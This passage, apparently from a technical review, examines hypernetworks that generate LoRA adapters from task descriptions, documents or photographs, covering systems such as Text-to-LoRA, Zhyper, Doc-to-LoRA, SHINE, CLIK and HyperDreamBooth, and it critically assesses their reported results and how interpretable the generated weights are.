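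The form of the generator's output may explain this result. In reconstruction training, the head outputs how many standard deviations each weight is from its average, and the system multiplies by the standard deviation and adds the average to get the weight. If a meaningless input leads to outputs near zero, the result is close to the average of the nine adapters, which is a constant that doesn't depend on the input. But S scored below the base model on random text, so meaningless inputs don't always lead to a useful adapter.

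This test used a description only to select one of nine adapters, so it doesn't show how the end-to-end generators would respond to a wrong description of a new task.

Charakorn and colleagues examined the activations of an end-to-end generator, version M, which was trained on 256 tasks. They gave it three new descriptions of each of the ten benchmarks. For each description, they recorded the 64 numbers that the generator computes from it and the activations just before the output head. They plotted both with t-SNE, which places points on a flat page so that neighbours in the original space stay close together. In both plots, the points clustered by task, and the two Python programming benchmarks lay side by side.

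Charakorn and colleagues conclude that the generator makes different adapters for different tasks and similar ones for similar tasks. The first plot is weak evidence for this because, as with HyperThink's codebook, the text encoder alone could explain the sorting by subject. The second plot shows that the sorting persists as far as the output head. Neither plot involves the base model, so neither shows what the adapters change in it.

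### Selecting a behaviour and explaining it

One of the training tasks is to "pick out the kth greatest number from a list of integers", in the words of one of its descriptions. A person could do this by sorting the list and counting down from the top, or by going through it once and keeping track of the k largest numbers so far. The description specifies the behaviour but not how the network should produce it, so the adapted model may use either of these methods or something else.

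The same goes for ARC's second-largest-number network, whose task fits in a sentence although most of its hidden neurons remain unexplained.

The descriptions for Text-to-LoRA are mostly of the selecting kind by design. GPT-4o mini was instructed to describe the topic of each task and the skills it requires, but not how to answer the question. It could include reasoning steps, so some descriptions contain hints about a method. One description of the kth-largest task, for example, includes a recommendation to practice sorting.

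End-to-end training does little to make the generator follow such hints. Each task has 128 descriptions, and training pairs all of them with the same questions and the same correct answers. If one description suggests sorting and another suggests a single pass through the list, the loss is lowest when both adapters give the same answers, which the generator can achieve by ignoring the difference. In that case, a stated method affects the adapter only by helping to identify the task the user means.

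This is convenient for users, who don't have to find the right phrasing. But it limits what they can change by editing the text, and *vSFT* presents such editing as an advantage of these adapters. Replacing "arithmetic" with "geography" will probably produce a different adapter, but replacing one method of arithmetic with another may change nothing.

Charakorn and colleagues do give an example in which the wording seems to affect the reasoning. The problem is to find the total number of sheep when Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The base model works out 20, 80 and 160 but adds them to get 240 instead of 260. With an adapter generated from the request "solve this task please", it makes the same mistake. A description about mathematical reasoning leads to the right total, and so does one about programming skill and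 algorithmic thinking. The two correct answers are laid out differently, which Charakorn and colleagues take as evidence that users can steer the model.

This is a single example that they chose, and mainly the presentation changed. The base model made only one error, in an addition. Neither of the successful descriptions explains how to add, though one urges the model to calculate correctly.

Researchers could test whether a description controls which method the model uses. They could generate adapters from two descriptions of the kth-largest task, one based on sorting and one on a single pass, and check the model's activations for the intermediate results each method requires. If the sorted list appeared only with the first adapter, the sorting description would explain part of the computation in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because its steps would match the network's.

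Drag-and-Drop LLMs, another system from 2025, is trained on saved adapters and generates LoRA adapters from a batch of the task's questions, without their answers. The questions can identify the task, but they don't state it or explain how to do it.

### Zhyper

Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Zhyper*, reduce the generator's output from whole factors to r numbers for each adapted matrix, where r is the rank. The adapted layer computes

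h = W₀x + B diag(z) A x

A and B are learned during training and stay the same for every task. The generator takes the description and outputs only z, and diag(z) multiplies each of the r numbers in Ax by the corresponding number in z. At rank 8, the change to the matrix is

B diag(z) A = z_1 b_1 a_1 + z_2 b_2 a_2 + … + z_8 b_8 a_8

where b_k is a column of B and a_k is a row of A. Each term is a fixed piece that detects one pattern in the layer's input and adds another pattern to its output. The number z_k sets its strength, much like the mixing amounts for the templates in Ha and colleagues' image classifiers.

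Mistral has 64 adapted matrices, so the description determines 512 strengths in total. Of the system's 4.21 million trained parameters, 3.41 million are in the shared factors. The description can increase each piece's strength, reduce it or make it negative, but what the pieces do to the model is already fixed.

This makes Zhyper easier to study than Text-to-LoRA, because researchers would have 512 pieces to examine rather than 3.4 million new weights for every description. The pieces are also better defined than the columns of B in an ordinary LoRA adapter, which we can blend without changing the result, as with Ha and colleagues' templates. Zhyper uses the same pieces for every task and changes only their strengths, so blends of them would not fit all the tasks, as long as the pieces are independent and different tasks use them in different proportions. Only their order and scale are arbitrary.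 Abdalla and colleagues also tried a version in which the generator outputs a full 8 by 8 matrix in place of diag(z), which would let us blend the pieces again.

Zhyper's scores are close to those of Text-to-LoRA. Abdalla and colleagues retrained the main competing methods and tested them on the same ten benchmarks.

| Method | Rank | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter for all tasks | 8 | 3.4 million | 65.4 |
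| Zhyper | 8 | 4.2 million | 65.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA, L | 8 | 55 million | 66.7 |
| Text-to-LoRA, L | 16 | 110 million | 66.4 |

Abdalla and colleagues claim that Zhyper uses up to 26 times fewer parameters than the best existing methods, but this compares Zhyper at rank 8 with Text-to-LoRA at rank 16, the setting that did best on their validation data. At equal rank the ratio is about 13. The small version of Text-to-LoRA, with 4.9 million parameters, would have been closer in size. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between Zhyper, Text-to-LoRA and the single adapter, so it is uncertain whether the description improves performance at all on these benchmarks.

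The description mattered more when Abdalla and colleagues adapted the model to different cultures. They trained it on questions and answers from Reddit forums where people ask Germans, Indians and others about their countries, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about customs. Zhyper averaged 68.8 per cent, compared with 65.4 for a single adapter and 63.4 for the base model with the description in its prompt.

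For countries in the training data, a task number again did as well as text (70.3 per cent against 70.2). Countries outside it have no task number, and for them descriptions gave 67.8 per cent, compared with 64.9 for the single adapter. But the details in the descriptions didn't seem to help, and the name of the country was apparently enough. Commands such as "Think like a Brazilian" averaged 69.6 per cent, while descriptions of national traits averaged 68.0.

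Some scores also depend on the answer's format. When asked which of four options lists common Indian spice blends, the model adapted by Text-to-LoRA replied "Garam masala", which is one such blend, but the test required a letter.

### Updates that correct a habit

*Can we compress backpropagation into a model?* (Cohen and Shapira, 2026), a self-published post from November, describes a generator trained on thousands of tasks, each paired with an adapter found by ordinary training. The generator takes a one-paragraph task description and produces an update for Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. Cohen and Shapira compared the updated model with the base model given the same paragraph in its prompt. The updated model scored higher on 59 of 75 public benchmarks and lower on 8. On the other 8, the scores differed by a few points at most.

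For 44 of the 59 gains, the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. Some benchmarks are less new to the generator than others because Cohen and Shapira built training tasks from the same datasets, although they removed any test questions that appeared in training. In another comparison, they gave the generator 16 labelled examples and trained a LoRA adapter on the same 16. The generated update did better than the trained adapter on 24 benchmarks and worse on 14.

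Cohen and Shapira think that the updates correct for tendencies in the base model that interfere with tasks, such as favouring one option or label, or giving long answers. Their largest reported gain fits this account. It was on ComVE, where the model must pick which of two sentences goes against common sense. The base model scored 50.0 per cent when prompted with the task description and 51.2 per cent when prompted with dozens of examples instead. With the generated update, it scored 91.1 per cent.

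For example, the model's preference for option A over option B might be the sum of a fixed leaning of 3 and a judgement about the sentences, which is 2 when A is correct and −2 when B is correct. The total is 5 or 1, so the model always picks A and is right half the time. An update that subtracts 3 leaves 2 or −2, so the model is always right, although its judgement of the sentences has not changed.

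A model that always picks the same option would score 50 per cent if each option is correct equally often. The generator might have supplied some of the missing common sense, but removing a fixed preference is a simpler explanation for a 41-point jump. That explanation also fits Cohen and Shapira's results on NQ-open and WebQuestions, where the model has to recall facts. Scores fell on both, and removing a preference can't supply facts the model lacks.

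They compare their work with an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra directly edited the weights of another small Qwen model. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the details. Astra changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights, and the model's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The score rose because the model repeated itself less, not because it had learned any mathematics. Before the edit, 93 per cent of its answers ran to the length limit because it kept repeating parts of its reasoning, and the edit reduced this to 33 per cent. Its score on a test of following instructions also rose, from 21 to 62.3 per cent. The method did not significantly improve the mathematics scores of a model that rarely got stuck in this way.

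If habits explain most of the gains, the task description doesn't describe what the update mainly changes. The ComVE description, for example, is about common sense, but the update may mainly remove a preference for one position in a list. Someone who had read only the description might expect the updated model to show better common sense in conversation, where there are no options to choose from, and could easily be wrong.

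Researchers could check this by applying the ComVE update to two-option tests on unrelated subjects. If it raises those scores too, most of the change has little to do with common sense. They could also reverse the order of the options to see whether the base model's choices depend on a sentence's position or its content.

Habits such as answering in the required form may also account for much of what Text-to-LoRA achieves. Mistral scored 45.0 per cent on WinoGrande, worse than guessing between the two options, possibly because some of its answers were not in the required form. The instructions to GPT-4o mini prohibited mentioning the answer format, so an adapter that corrects the format does something the description leaves out. A single adapter trained on many multiple-choice tasks could learn the same correction, which would explain why it does nearly as well without a description.

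The 8 benchmarks on which Cohen and Shapira's updates lowered the score include TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias. The correct answer to the ambiguous questions is that there isn't enough information to decide. An update that made the model more likely to pick a definite answer would lower its score on them, though the scores alone can't show whether this happened.

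## Adapters generated from documents and skills

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that turns a document, rather than a task description, into a LoRA adapter. A language model with the adapter can then answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

Much more of the information now comes from the input. A passage of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes at most 35,000 bits, while choosing among Text-to-LoRA's nine adapters took just over three bits. But a large generated adapter may have 21.2 million numbers, or 340 million bits at 16 bits per number, so nearly all of its bits come from the generator and the base model it uses to read the passage.

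### From a document to eight vectors per layer

Doc-to-LoRA's training method, context distillation, compares two copies of the same model. One copy has the document c in its prompt, and the other has only the adapter ΔW(c) generated from it. Both receive the question x, and the loss is

KL( p(y | x, c; W₀) ‖ p(y | x; W₀ + ΔW(c)) )

where W₀ stands for the frozen weights and y for the reply. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both copies give every possible next token the same probability, and grows as they disagree. Ordinary context distillation trains a new adapter for each document. Charakorn and colleagues instead train one generator on about 3.2 million passages, so that a new document needs only a single pass.

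In the main experiments, the base model is Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The adapter changes one matrix in each layer, at rank 8. The frozen base model reads the document and produces 2,304 activations for every token at each layer. The generator has to reduce these to a fixed size, however long the document is. It compares each of eight learned vectors, called queries, with every token's activations. For each query, it then takes a weighted average over all the tokens, giving more weight to those that match the query better. Several rounds of this produce eight vectors of 512 numbers for each layer.

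These eight vectors are the code, and an output head converts each one into one row of A and one column of B. For each layer, the code has 8 × 512 = 4,096 numbers and the two factors have 8 × (9,216 + 2,304) = 92,160. The complete adapter has about 2.4 million numbers. The generator has 309 million parameters, about 129 times as many.

On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the adapted model reached 82.5 per cent of the score that the base model gets with the passage in its prompt. Charakorn and colleagues also compared methods on 100 SQuAD examples. Doc-to-LoRA reached 86.6 per cent in under a second, while ordinary context distillation with 100 practice questions reached 65.0 per cent and took more than ten minutes per passage. An adapter trained on the test question itself reached 98.8 per cent. A rank-8 adapter can therefore hold what the model needs to answer one question,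 but preparing an adapter for every question someone might ask is harder.

### SHINE's memory vectors

*SHINE* uses a much larger code. It adds 148 learned "memory tokens" to the end of the text and runs the result through the base model, Qwen3-8B. During this pass, the base model has an extra rank-128 LoRA adapter, trained as part of the hypernetwork. SHINE saves the memory tokens' activations at every layer. Each token has 4,096 activations per layer, which gives 148 × 4,096 = 606,208 numbers per layer, exactly the number of parameters in each layer of the generated rank-8 adapter.

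A small transformer then mixes the saved vectors, alternating between vectors in the same layer and vectors in the same position at different layers. SHINE cuts the result into pieces and uses them directly as A and B. In Doc-to-LoRA, a layer's adapter depends only on activations from below it, but in SHINE, information from deep layers can also affect the adapters of shallow ones.

*SHINE* describes four ways of arranging the numbers in A and B. In two of them, the weight changes are products of pairs of memory vectors, which would help a researcher trace a change back to its source. Training converged much faster with the other two, which mix the vectors more thoroughly, and SHINE uses one of those.

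Pretraining uses six billion tokens of text. Half of the tasks are the reconstruction task described earlier. In the other half, called completion, the hypernetwork receives a text without its last 10 to 30 per cent, and the adapted model has to write out the whole text. Because the input lacks the ending, the hypernetwork or the base model has to supply it. A second stage trains the hypernetwork on questions and answers.

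On a test with 15 questions per passage, the adapted model scored 55.6 on F1, which measures how closely the words of a reply match those of the correct answer. The base model scored 23.2 without the passage and 69.4 with it. Generating the adapter took 0.3 seconds.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions require facts from several passages, SHINE scored 60.2, while the base model with the passages in its prompt scored 48.7. The adapter can't contain more information about the passages than the passages themselves do. The extra points probably come from SHINE's training, which included questions from this benchmark, so the hypernetwork could learn what the benchmark's answers usually look like.

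### What an output head costs

The simplest way to produce an adapter is to compute one hidden vector and pass it through a linear output head. For a hidden vector of width h and a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the head for a rank-r adapter needs

h × r × (d_in + d_out)

weights, ignoring offsets. As an illustration, take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 4 and a hidden width of 4,096. These are round dimensions and do not describe any particular system. The adapter has 4 × 8,192 = 32,768 numbers, and the head has 4,096 × 32,768 = 134 million weights. A model with 64 such matrices, each with its own head, would need 8.6 billion, more than many base models have.

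As with Ha and colleagues' templates, every adapter the head can produce lies on a plane. The 134 million weights define this plane, which has at most 4,096 dimensions.

Doc-to-LoRA needs a smaller head because it generates one rank at a time. In the illustration, the same head would convert four vectors in turn and would need 4,096 × 8,192 = 33.6 million weights, or 4.2 million if the vectors had 512 numbers each. SHINE has no head, since eight memory vectors of 4,096 numbers already contain the 32,768 numbers required, but it has to compute and mix far more vectors.

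### Generating the layers together

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, argue that the parts of an adapter need to be generated together. Their system, CLIK, divides the adapter into small blocks of weights. It starts from the same learned vectors for every document and refines them in 12 rounds. In each round, blocks exchange information within and across layers, and every block draws on the document. CLIK keeps the document at full length throughout, whereas Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE reduce it to a fixed number of vectors.

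CLIK generates the rank-16 adapter of 21.2 million numbers mentioned above, which covers three matrices in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B. It averaged an F1 of 30.0 on six sets of questions. Zhong and colleagues then removed parts of the generator and widened others to keep its size about the same. The average fell to 27.6 without exchange between layers, 19.8 without exchange within layers, and 11.4 without either. Coordinating the weights within a layer therefore matters more than coordinating the layers.

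They also retrained Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE to generate adapters of the same size for the same base model.

| Generator | Parameters | Training, GPU-hours | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.89 billion | 13,000 | 13.6 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, enlarged | 1.01 billion | 13,100 | 13.7 |
| SHINE | 0.48 billion | 13,600 | 21.2 |
| SHINE, enlarged | 1.00 billion | 23,700 | 25.3 |
| CLIK, half depth | 0.51 billion | 23,500 | 23.7 |
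| CLIK | 1.01 billion | 39,100 | 30.0 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that CLIK's advantage comes from its architecture, not its size. The comparison with SHINE is less clear when accounting for computation, because the enlarged SHINE scored higher than the smaller CLIK and took about the same number of GPU-hours.

The score for Doc-to-LoRA is also misleading. It is lower than the base model's average of 16.8 without any document. But on SQuAD, the replies contained 79 per cent of the words in the correct answers, close to CLIK's 82 per cent. They also contained many other words, which lowers F1. Unlike the original Doc-to-LoRA, the retrained version had not been trained to give short answers.

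### Larger generators and more data

*Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) measures how performance changes with the size of the generator. The generator receives a few facts in words, such as the capital of a country, and produces a rank-4 adapter. Each question follows a chain of up to four facts in a large database, and each input contains one fact from the chain and several irrelevant ones.

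They report the loss rather than the share of correct answers, and fit it with a power law, L = a·x^b, where x is the quantity they vary. For generator width, b is −0.096, so doubling the width reduces the loss by 6.4 per cent (2^(−0.096) = 0.936). The table gives the same calculation for the other quantities.

| Quantity doubled | Reduction in loss, familiar subjects | Reduction, new subjects and wording |
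|---|---|---|
| Generator width | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Generator depth | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Facts per input | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Size of the base model | 14.5% | 7.1% |

At this rate, halving the loss on familiar subjects would take a generator about 1,400 times as wide. The curves are shallow but steady over the range Dhankhar and colleagues tested. They recommend spending a fixed budget on a larger base model first. However, the rows of the table aren't in the same units, since doubling a transformer's width roughly quadruples the weights inside its layers. The exponents alone therefore aren't enough to decide how to divide a budget.

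The design of the questions may explain why a larger base model does better. When an answer depends on four facts and the input contains only one, the other three most likely come from the base model, because the test facts did not appear in the generator's training. Adding facts to the input also helps, which is more surprising because the added facts are irrelevant to the question. They may give the generator more practice in finding the relevant one.

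The kind of training text matters as well. When Zhong and colleagues trained CLIK only on SQuAD, it scored 20.9 on SQuAD's own test questions. Training on a large, general collection of web pages raised the score to 46.3.

Size is a practical problem too. Dhankhar and colleagues' generator grew to about 2.5 billion parameters for a base model of 1.5 billion.

### Which part comes from the document?

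A correct answer doesn't prove that the adapter contains the document, because the base model may have been able to answer correctly already. Zhong and colleagues therefore made two copies of a passage that differed only in one invented name, number or date. They generated an adapter from each copy and asked both adapted models the same question. In another test, the passage contradicted a well-known fact, for instance by giving a false location for a famous landmark.

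| Model | Gives the value in its own copy | Both copies correct | Follows the false passage | Gives the real fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no passage | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Passage in the prompt | 93.8% | 88.6% | 84.7% | 11.9% |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained | 43.2% | 22.8% | 37.9% | 55.4% |
| SHINE, retrained | 53.2% | 34.9% | 39.0% | 43.0% |
| CLIK | 72.5% | 56.3% | 56.1% | 32.4% |

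The first two columns are strong evidence that specific facts pass from the document into the weights, because the two adapters differ only in the document they were generated from. The columns also show that a person who knows the document can often predict the adapted model's output. But the prediction is less reliable than when the document is in the prompt, especially where the document conflicts with what the base model learned in training.

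Much of an adapter is nearly the same for every document. CLIK adapts the gate, up and down projection matrices in each layer. Zhong and colleagues swapped parts between adapters generated from different passages and measured F1 on SQuAD.

| Part taken from another passage's adapter | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 |
| Gate and up, both factors | 40.5 |
| Down, factor A | 44.9 |
| Down, factor B | 8.1 |
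| Whole adapter | 7.2 |

This test alone can't establish that the document's information is in factor B of the down projection. Different pairs of factors can have the same product, so a B from one adapter may not fit an A from another, wherever the information is. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this and trained a second system, CLIK-B, in which everything except that B is fixed after training. The generator then produces only 1.47 million numbers per document, and the other 93 per cent of the adapter is the same for all documents. CLIK-B averaged 26.4, against 30.0 for the full system, so varying B alone is enough for most of the performance. The drop was larger on questions that combine several facts.

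According to Zhong and colleagues, the fixed part mainly contains how to answer questions, and the variable part mainly contains the document. The fixed part still matters a great deal. Removing the gate and up factors, which vary little between documents, from an ordinary CLIK adapter lowered F1 on SQuAD to 13.2. An explanation of how the model recalls a fact would therefore have to include weights unrelated to that fact.

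The generator can also introduce behavior that its input does not call for. Charakorn and colleagues generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and tested the adapted model on SQuAD questions without the relevant passages. It scored 0.096, while the base model with that sentence in its prompt scored 0.201. The sentence contains no facts that could mislead the model, so a reader of the input alone would not expect this drop. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to treat every question as being about the input document, because this was always true in training.

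CLIK appears to cause less harm. With an adapter from an unrelated passage, accuracy was 17.5 per cent, close to the base model's 18.4. Yet in the exchange test above, replacing the whole adapter reduced F1 to 7.2, about half the base model's SQuAD score without an adapter. Longer replies could explain the difference, since they lower F1 even when they contain the answer.

Charakorn and colleagues used only text to train a version of Doc-to-LoRA that reads the document with a different model, one that can also process images. They then gave the reading model photographs and generated adapters for Gemma-2-2B, which can't process images. The adapted Gemma chose the right label from ten options 75 per cent of the time. The reading model recognised what was in the photographs, the generator translated that information into weights, and Gemma used it to choose a label. The generator must therefore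 have learned a translation that applies beyond the texts it was trained on.

### Do generated adapters add up?

Doc-to-LoRA handles a long document by dividing it into chunks and generating an adapter for each. It stacks the A factors on top of one another and places the B factors side by side, which gives

BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

The weight changes are added together, but their effects don't necessarily add, because the layers are not linear and each passes altered activations to the next.

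In one test, Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in a long text. They had trained the generator on texts of at most 256 tokens, split into at most eight chunks. With the generated adapters, the base model still recovered the number almost perfectly from 40,000 tokens in 40 chunks, five times the length it can normally process. Only one chunk contained anything the model had to remember, so the test shows that adding the other 39 adapters did little harm, but not that the model can combine facts from several chunks.

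The adapters can also be added together partly because training encourages it. The main version of Doc-to-LoRA first learned to generate single adapters, then trained for another 20,000 steps in which many of the documents were split into chunks. Training was unstable when the hypernetwork had to generate several adapters from the start.

SHINE's version for long documents also joins its adapters, but how the base model processes each chunk depends on the earlier ones. On long inputs from HotpotQA, where answers depend on more than one passage, this version raised F1 from 27.0 to 32.7, while putting the text in the prompt raised it to 55.9. *SHINE* attributes the gap to limited training.

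Updating an existing adapter is harder still. Zhong and colleagues gave CLIK its previous adapter along with the latest question and answer, hoping to avoid another pass over the whole document. Average F1 on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2. CLIK had been trained only to turn text into weights. Weights are also a harder input than text, because the same adapter can be represented by infinitely many different sets of weights.

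Researchers could use the paired passages to test addition more exactly. They could subtract one adapter in a pair from the other, which leaves only the effect of the changed fact. They could then add this difference to a third adapter and see whether only the model's answer about that fact changes. If so, they would have a separate set of weights for a single fact, small enough to study.

### Instructions and skills

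The input can also be an instruction or a written procedure, which developers of software agents often call a skill. The *vSFT* proposal depends on such inputs because it turns verbal feedback into weights.

In a simple test, Charakorn and colleagues generated the adapter from a question and put the passage in the prompt. On average, the replies contained 59 per cent of the words in the correct answers, which they take to suggest that the generator can handle more than facts. But only 4 per cent of the words in the replies belonged to the answer. A model given the passage without a question might score similarly by repeating much of the passage, and their comparison doesn't include such a model. A few printed replies do address the question, such as "The Panthers defeated the Cardinals", so at least some of the question's content reached the model.

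CLIK offers some evidence that adapters can carry a style of answering. In each conversation, Zhong and colleagues asked five questions about one document. After each answer, they added the question and answer to the document and generated a new adapter. On ROPES, which tests reasoning from background information, average F1 rose from 49.4 to 62.1. They attribute such gains to the new adapters picking up patterns in the conversation, such as short answers. The added text never states a rule about length, so the generator would have to infer it from examples.

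CLIK-B stores documents nearly as well as CLIK, but Zhong and colleagues say it is substantially worse at following instructions. One variable factor per layer is apparently enough to hold a document's facts, while a new behavior may require changes to the parts that CLIK-B keeps fixed.

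## Adapters for image diffusion models, and whether their directions can be named

An adapter's effect is easier to judge when the output is a picture, because anyone can see whether the face in it has a beard. A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a prompt. To personalise the model, an engineer trains it on a few photographs of one person with the prompt "a [V] face", where [V] is a rare token that comes to stand for that person. Afterwards, the prompt "a [V] face as a rock star" produces a picture of that person as a rock star. DreamBooth, the standard method, changes all the weights in the denoising network and the text encoder, and storing them takes more than a gigabyte per person.

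### What Stable Diffusion users call a hypernetwork

Among Stable Diffusion users, "hypernetwork" usually means a small network attached to the model's cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture. NovelAI, a company that offers AI tools for writing stories and making images, developed these networks, and points out that they are unrelated to Ha and colleagues' hypernetworks. They change some of the numbers passing through a layer rather than generating weights. The page *Textual Inversion*, on a wiki for Stable Diffusion users, describes them as a way of fine-tuning a model "without touching any of its weights".

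If a module is a single linear layer M, an engineer could merge it into the weights W of the layer before it, because M(Wx) = (MW)x. But the numbers in M come from ordinary training, not from a second network.

### HyperDreamBooth's random basis

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HyperDreamBooth*, trained a hypernetwork in the proper sense, which turns a single photograph of a face into an adapter for Stable Diffusion. The adapter has rank 1, and they shrink it further by writing its two factors as

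B = Pb

A = aQ

For a matrix with n outputs and m inputs, P is n by 100 and Q is 50 by m. Ruiz and colleagues draw P and Q at random and freeze them, so only the 100 numbers in b and the 50 in a differ from one person to another. The whole adapter has about 30,000 numbers and takes up 120 kilobytes, compared with about 386,000 numbers and 1.6 megabytes for an ordinary rank-1 adapter for the same model.

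Unlike Ha and colleagues' templates, which contain much of what their classifier learned, P and Q are random and contain nothing about faces. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that it is surprising that so few numbers in a random basis are enough. They are probably enough because the base model can already draw faces of every kind in every style, so the adapter only has to push it towards one particular face.

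The 120-kilobyte file is useless without the basis and the base model. With a different P and Q, the same 30,000 numbers would make an unrelated change to the weights. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the basis contains 150,000 numbers, a thousand times as many as the file stores for that matrix. An engineer can regenerate the basis from a random seed, so it adds very little to the description length, but the base model can't be regenerated this way.

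An image encoder processes the photograph once. A small transformer then predicts the adapter's weights, starting from zero and refining them over several rounds. Ruiz and colleagues trained the system on 15,000 celebrity photographs, after training a separate adapter for each one. Their loss combines reconstruction training, which penalizes distance from the saved adapter, with end-to-end training, which penalizes error in removing noise.

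They found that the predicted adapter usually gets the person's gender, facial hair, hair colour and skin colour right but misses finer details, so they fine-tune it on the same photograph for 40 steps. They raise the rank above 1 for this stage, which makes the finished adapter larger than 120 kilobytes.

Personalising the model takes about 20 seconds, 15 times faster than DreamBooth's five minutes. The paper's figure of 25 times comes from comparing training steps, 40 against 1,000.

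Ruiz and colleagues tested the system on 100 people with 30 prompts. In the table, the face score uses a face-recognition network to compare the generated face with the photograph. The DINO score uses DINO, a general image network, to measure how similar the two pictures are overall. The prompt score measures how well the generated picture matches the prompt. Higher is better for all three.

| Method | Face | DINO | Prompt |
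|---|---|---|---|
| HyperDreamBooth | 0.655 | 0.473 | 0.286 |
| Hypernetwork without fine-tuning | 0.631 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning without hypernetwork | 0.647 | 0.392 | 0.299 |
| DreamBooth | 0.618 | 0.441 | 0.282 |

The face score is unreliable here. When Ruiz and colleagues cut DreamBooth's training from 1,200 steps to 40, its face score barely changed (0.616), although its DINO score fell to 0.360. They explain that the recognition network is biased towards realistic faces, whereas many prompts ask for cartoons or paintings. When they asked people which pictures looked more like the person, HyperDreamBooth won 64.8 per cent of the comparisons with DreamBooth and lost 23.3 per cent, with the rest undecided.

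The full method produces images that resemble the photograph more closely than those from either half alone, but they follow the prompt slightly less well. Later systems faced the same trade-off.

### Generating the adapter without fine-tuning

HyperDreamBooth needs thousands of trained adapters as examples, and preparing them took 50 days of computing on one graphics card, according to *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (Shrestha, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). In *HyperNet Fields*, Hedlin, Hayat and colleagues (2025) avoid this preparation by training a hypernetwork to imitate the path that the weights take during fine-tuning. But their system still needs about 20 seconds of fine-tuning for each person to give good results.

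Shrestha and colleagues use only end-to-end training. Their first attempt produced faces that resembled the photograph but ignored much of the prompt. They attribute this to the hypernetwork producing the finished adapter in one step, with no chance to stop early. Engineers stop DreamBooth fine-tuning early because the model gradually stops following prompts as the likeness improves.

Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss,

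λ‖h(x)‖²

where h(x) is the list of generated adapter weights for photograph x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the adapter small, much as stopping early would. They compared methods on celebrity faces, using the same version of Stable Diffusion as Ruiz and colleagues.

| Method | Face | DINO | Prompt | Fine-tuning per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.356 | 0.539 | 0.275 | 180 seconds |
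| HyperNet Fields, fine-tuned | 0.325 | 0.605 | 0.268 | 20 seconds |
| HyperNet Fields | 0.157 | 0.532 | 0.284 | None |
| Shrestha and colleagues, no penalty | 0.265 | 0.723 | 0.226 | None |
| Shrestha and colleagues, with penalty | 0.250 | 0.639 | 0.269 | None |

These scores are not comparable with those in the previous table, where DreamBooth's face score was 0.618. Shrestha and colleagues claim to match fine-tuned methods without fine-tuning. Their DINO score supports this, but their face score is well below DreamBooth's. If the face score is reliable, a picture can resemble the photograph overall while the person in it is harder to recognise.

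In another experiment, Shrestha and colleagues generated adapters for objects and animals of any kind. They used a larger model, SDXL, with IP-Adapter Plus, a module that already passes the photograph to the model by another route. The generated weights raised the DINO score, which measures resemblance to the subject, from 0.693 to 0.739, so most of the resemblance was there without them. For subjects with several photographs, they generated an adapter from each photograph and averaged the weights. The averaged adapters scored well, which suggests that adapters for the same subject lie close together and that the weights between them also work.

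Other recent systems generate larger adapters. Shrestha and colleagues' adapter for faces has 223,500 numbers, about seven times as many as HyperDreamBooth's. *LoFA* (2025) presents a two-stage hypernetwork that predicts complete LoRA weights without compression. *HyperLoRA* (2025), a different system from the dialect one of the same name, is for portraits. These systems make personalisation faster or more faithful, but the photograph is still the only part of the process that a person can interpret.

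### Sixty-five thousand faces

*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (Dravid et al., 2024) provides the strongest evidence that adapter weights themselves can have readable structure. Dravid and colleagues collected about 65,000 adapters, each trained to make Stable Diffusion draw one particular face, and looked for patterns among them.

Each adapter began with a celebrity photograph that people had already labelled for attributes such as beards and pale skin. Another image model generated ten pictures of the same face, and DreamBooth training on those pictures produced a rank-1 adapter. The adapter consists of 99,648 numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

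Dravid and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Any adapter is approximately the average adapter plus some amount of each component:

θ ≈ θ_average + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β_m w_m

This is an affine generator with the coefficients β as its code, like the one in Ha and colleagues' MNIST experiment. Dravid and colleagues, however, calculated the plane from saved adapters instead of training it on the task. When they chose new coefficients at random from the range found among the saved adapters, the resulting models drew consistent, realistic faces of people who were not in the collection.

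The plane also helps when only one photograph is available. Dravid and colleagues trained 10,000 coefficients on a single photograph and measured the likeness with a face-recognition network. The likeness scored 0.64, compared with 0.43 for an ordinary rank-1 adapter trained on one photograph and 0.69 for one trained on several. Ordinary training tends to memorise the photograph, whereas the plane mostly contains adapters that produce plausible faces. When the input was a painting or a cartoon, the model drew a realistic person with similar features.

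The 10,000 components that make this possible contain almost a billion numbers, ten thousand times as many as one adapter.

### Finding a direction for an attribute

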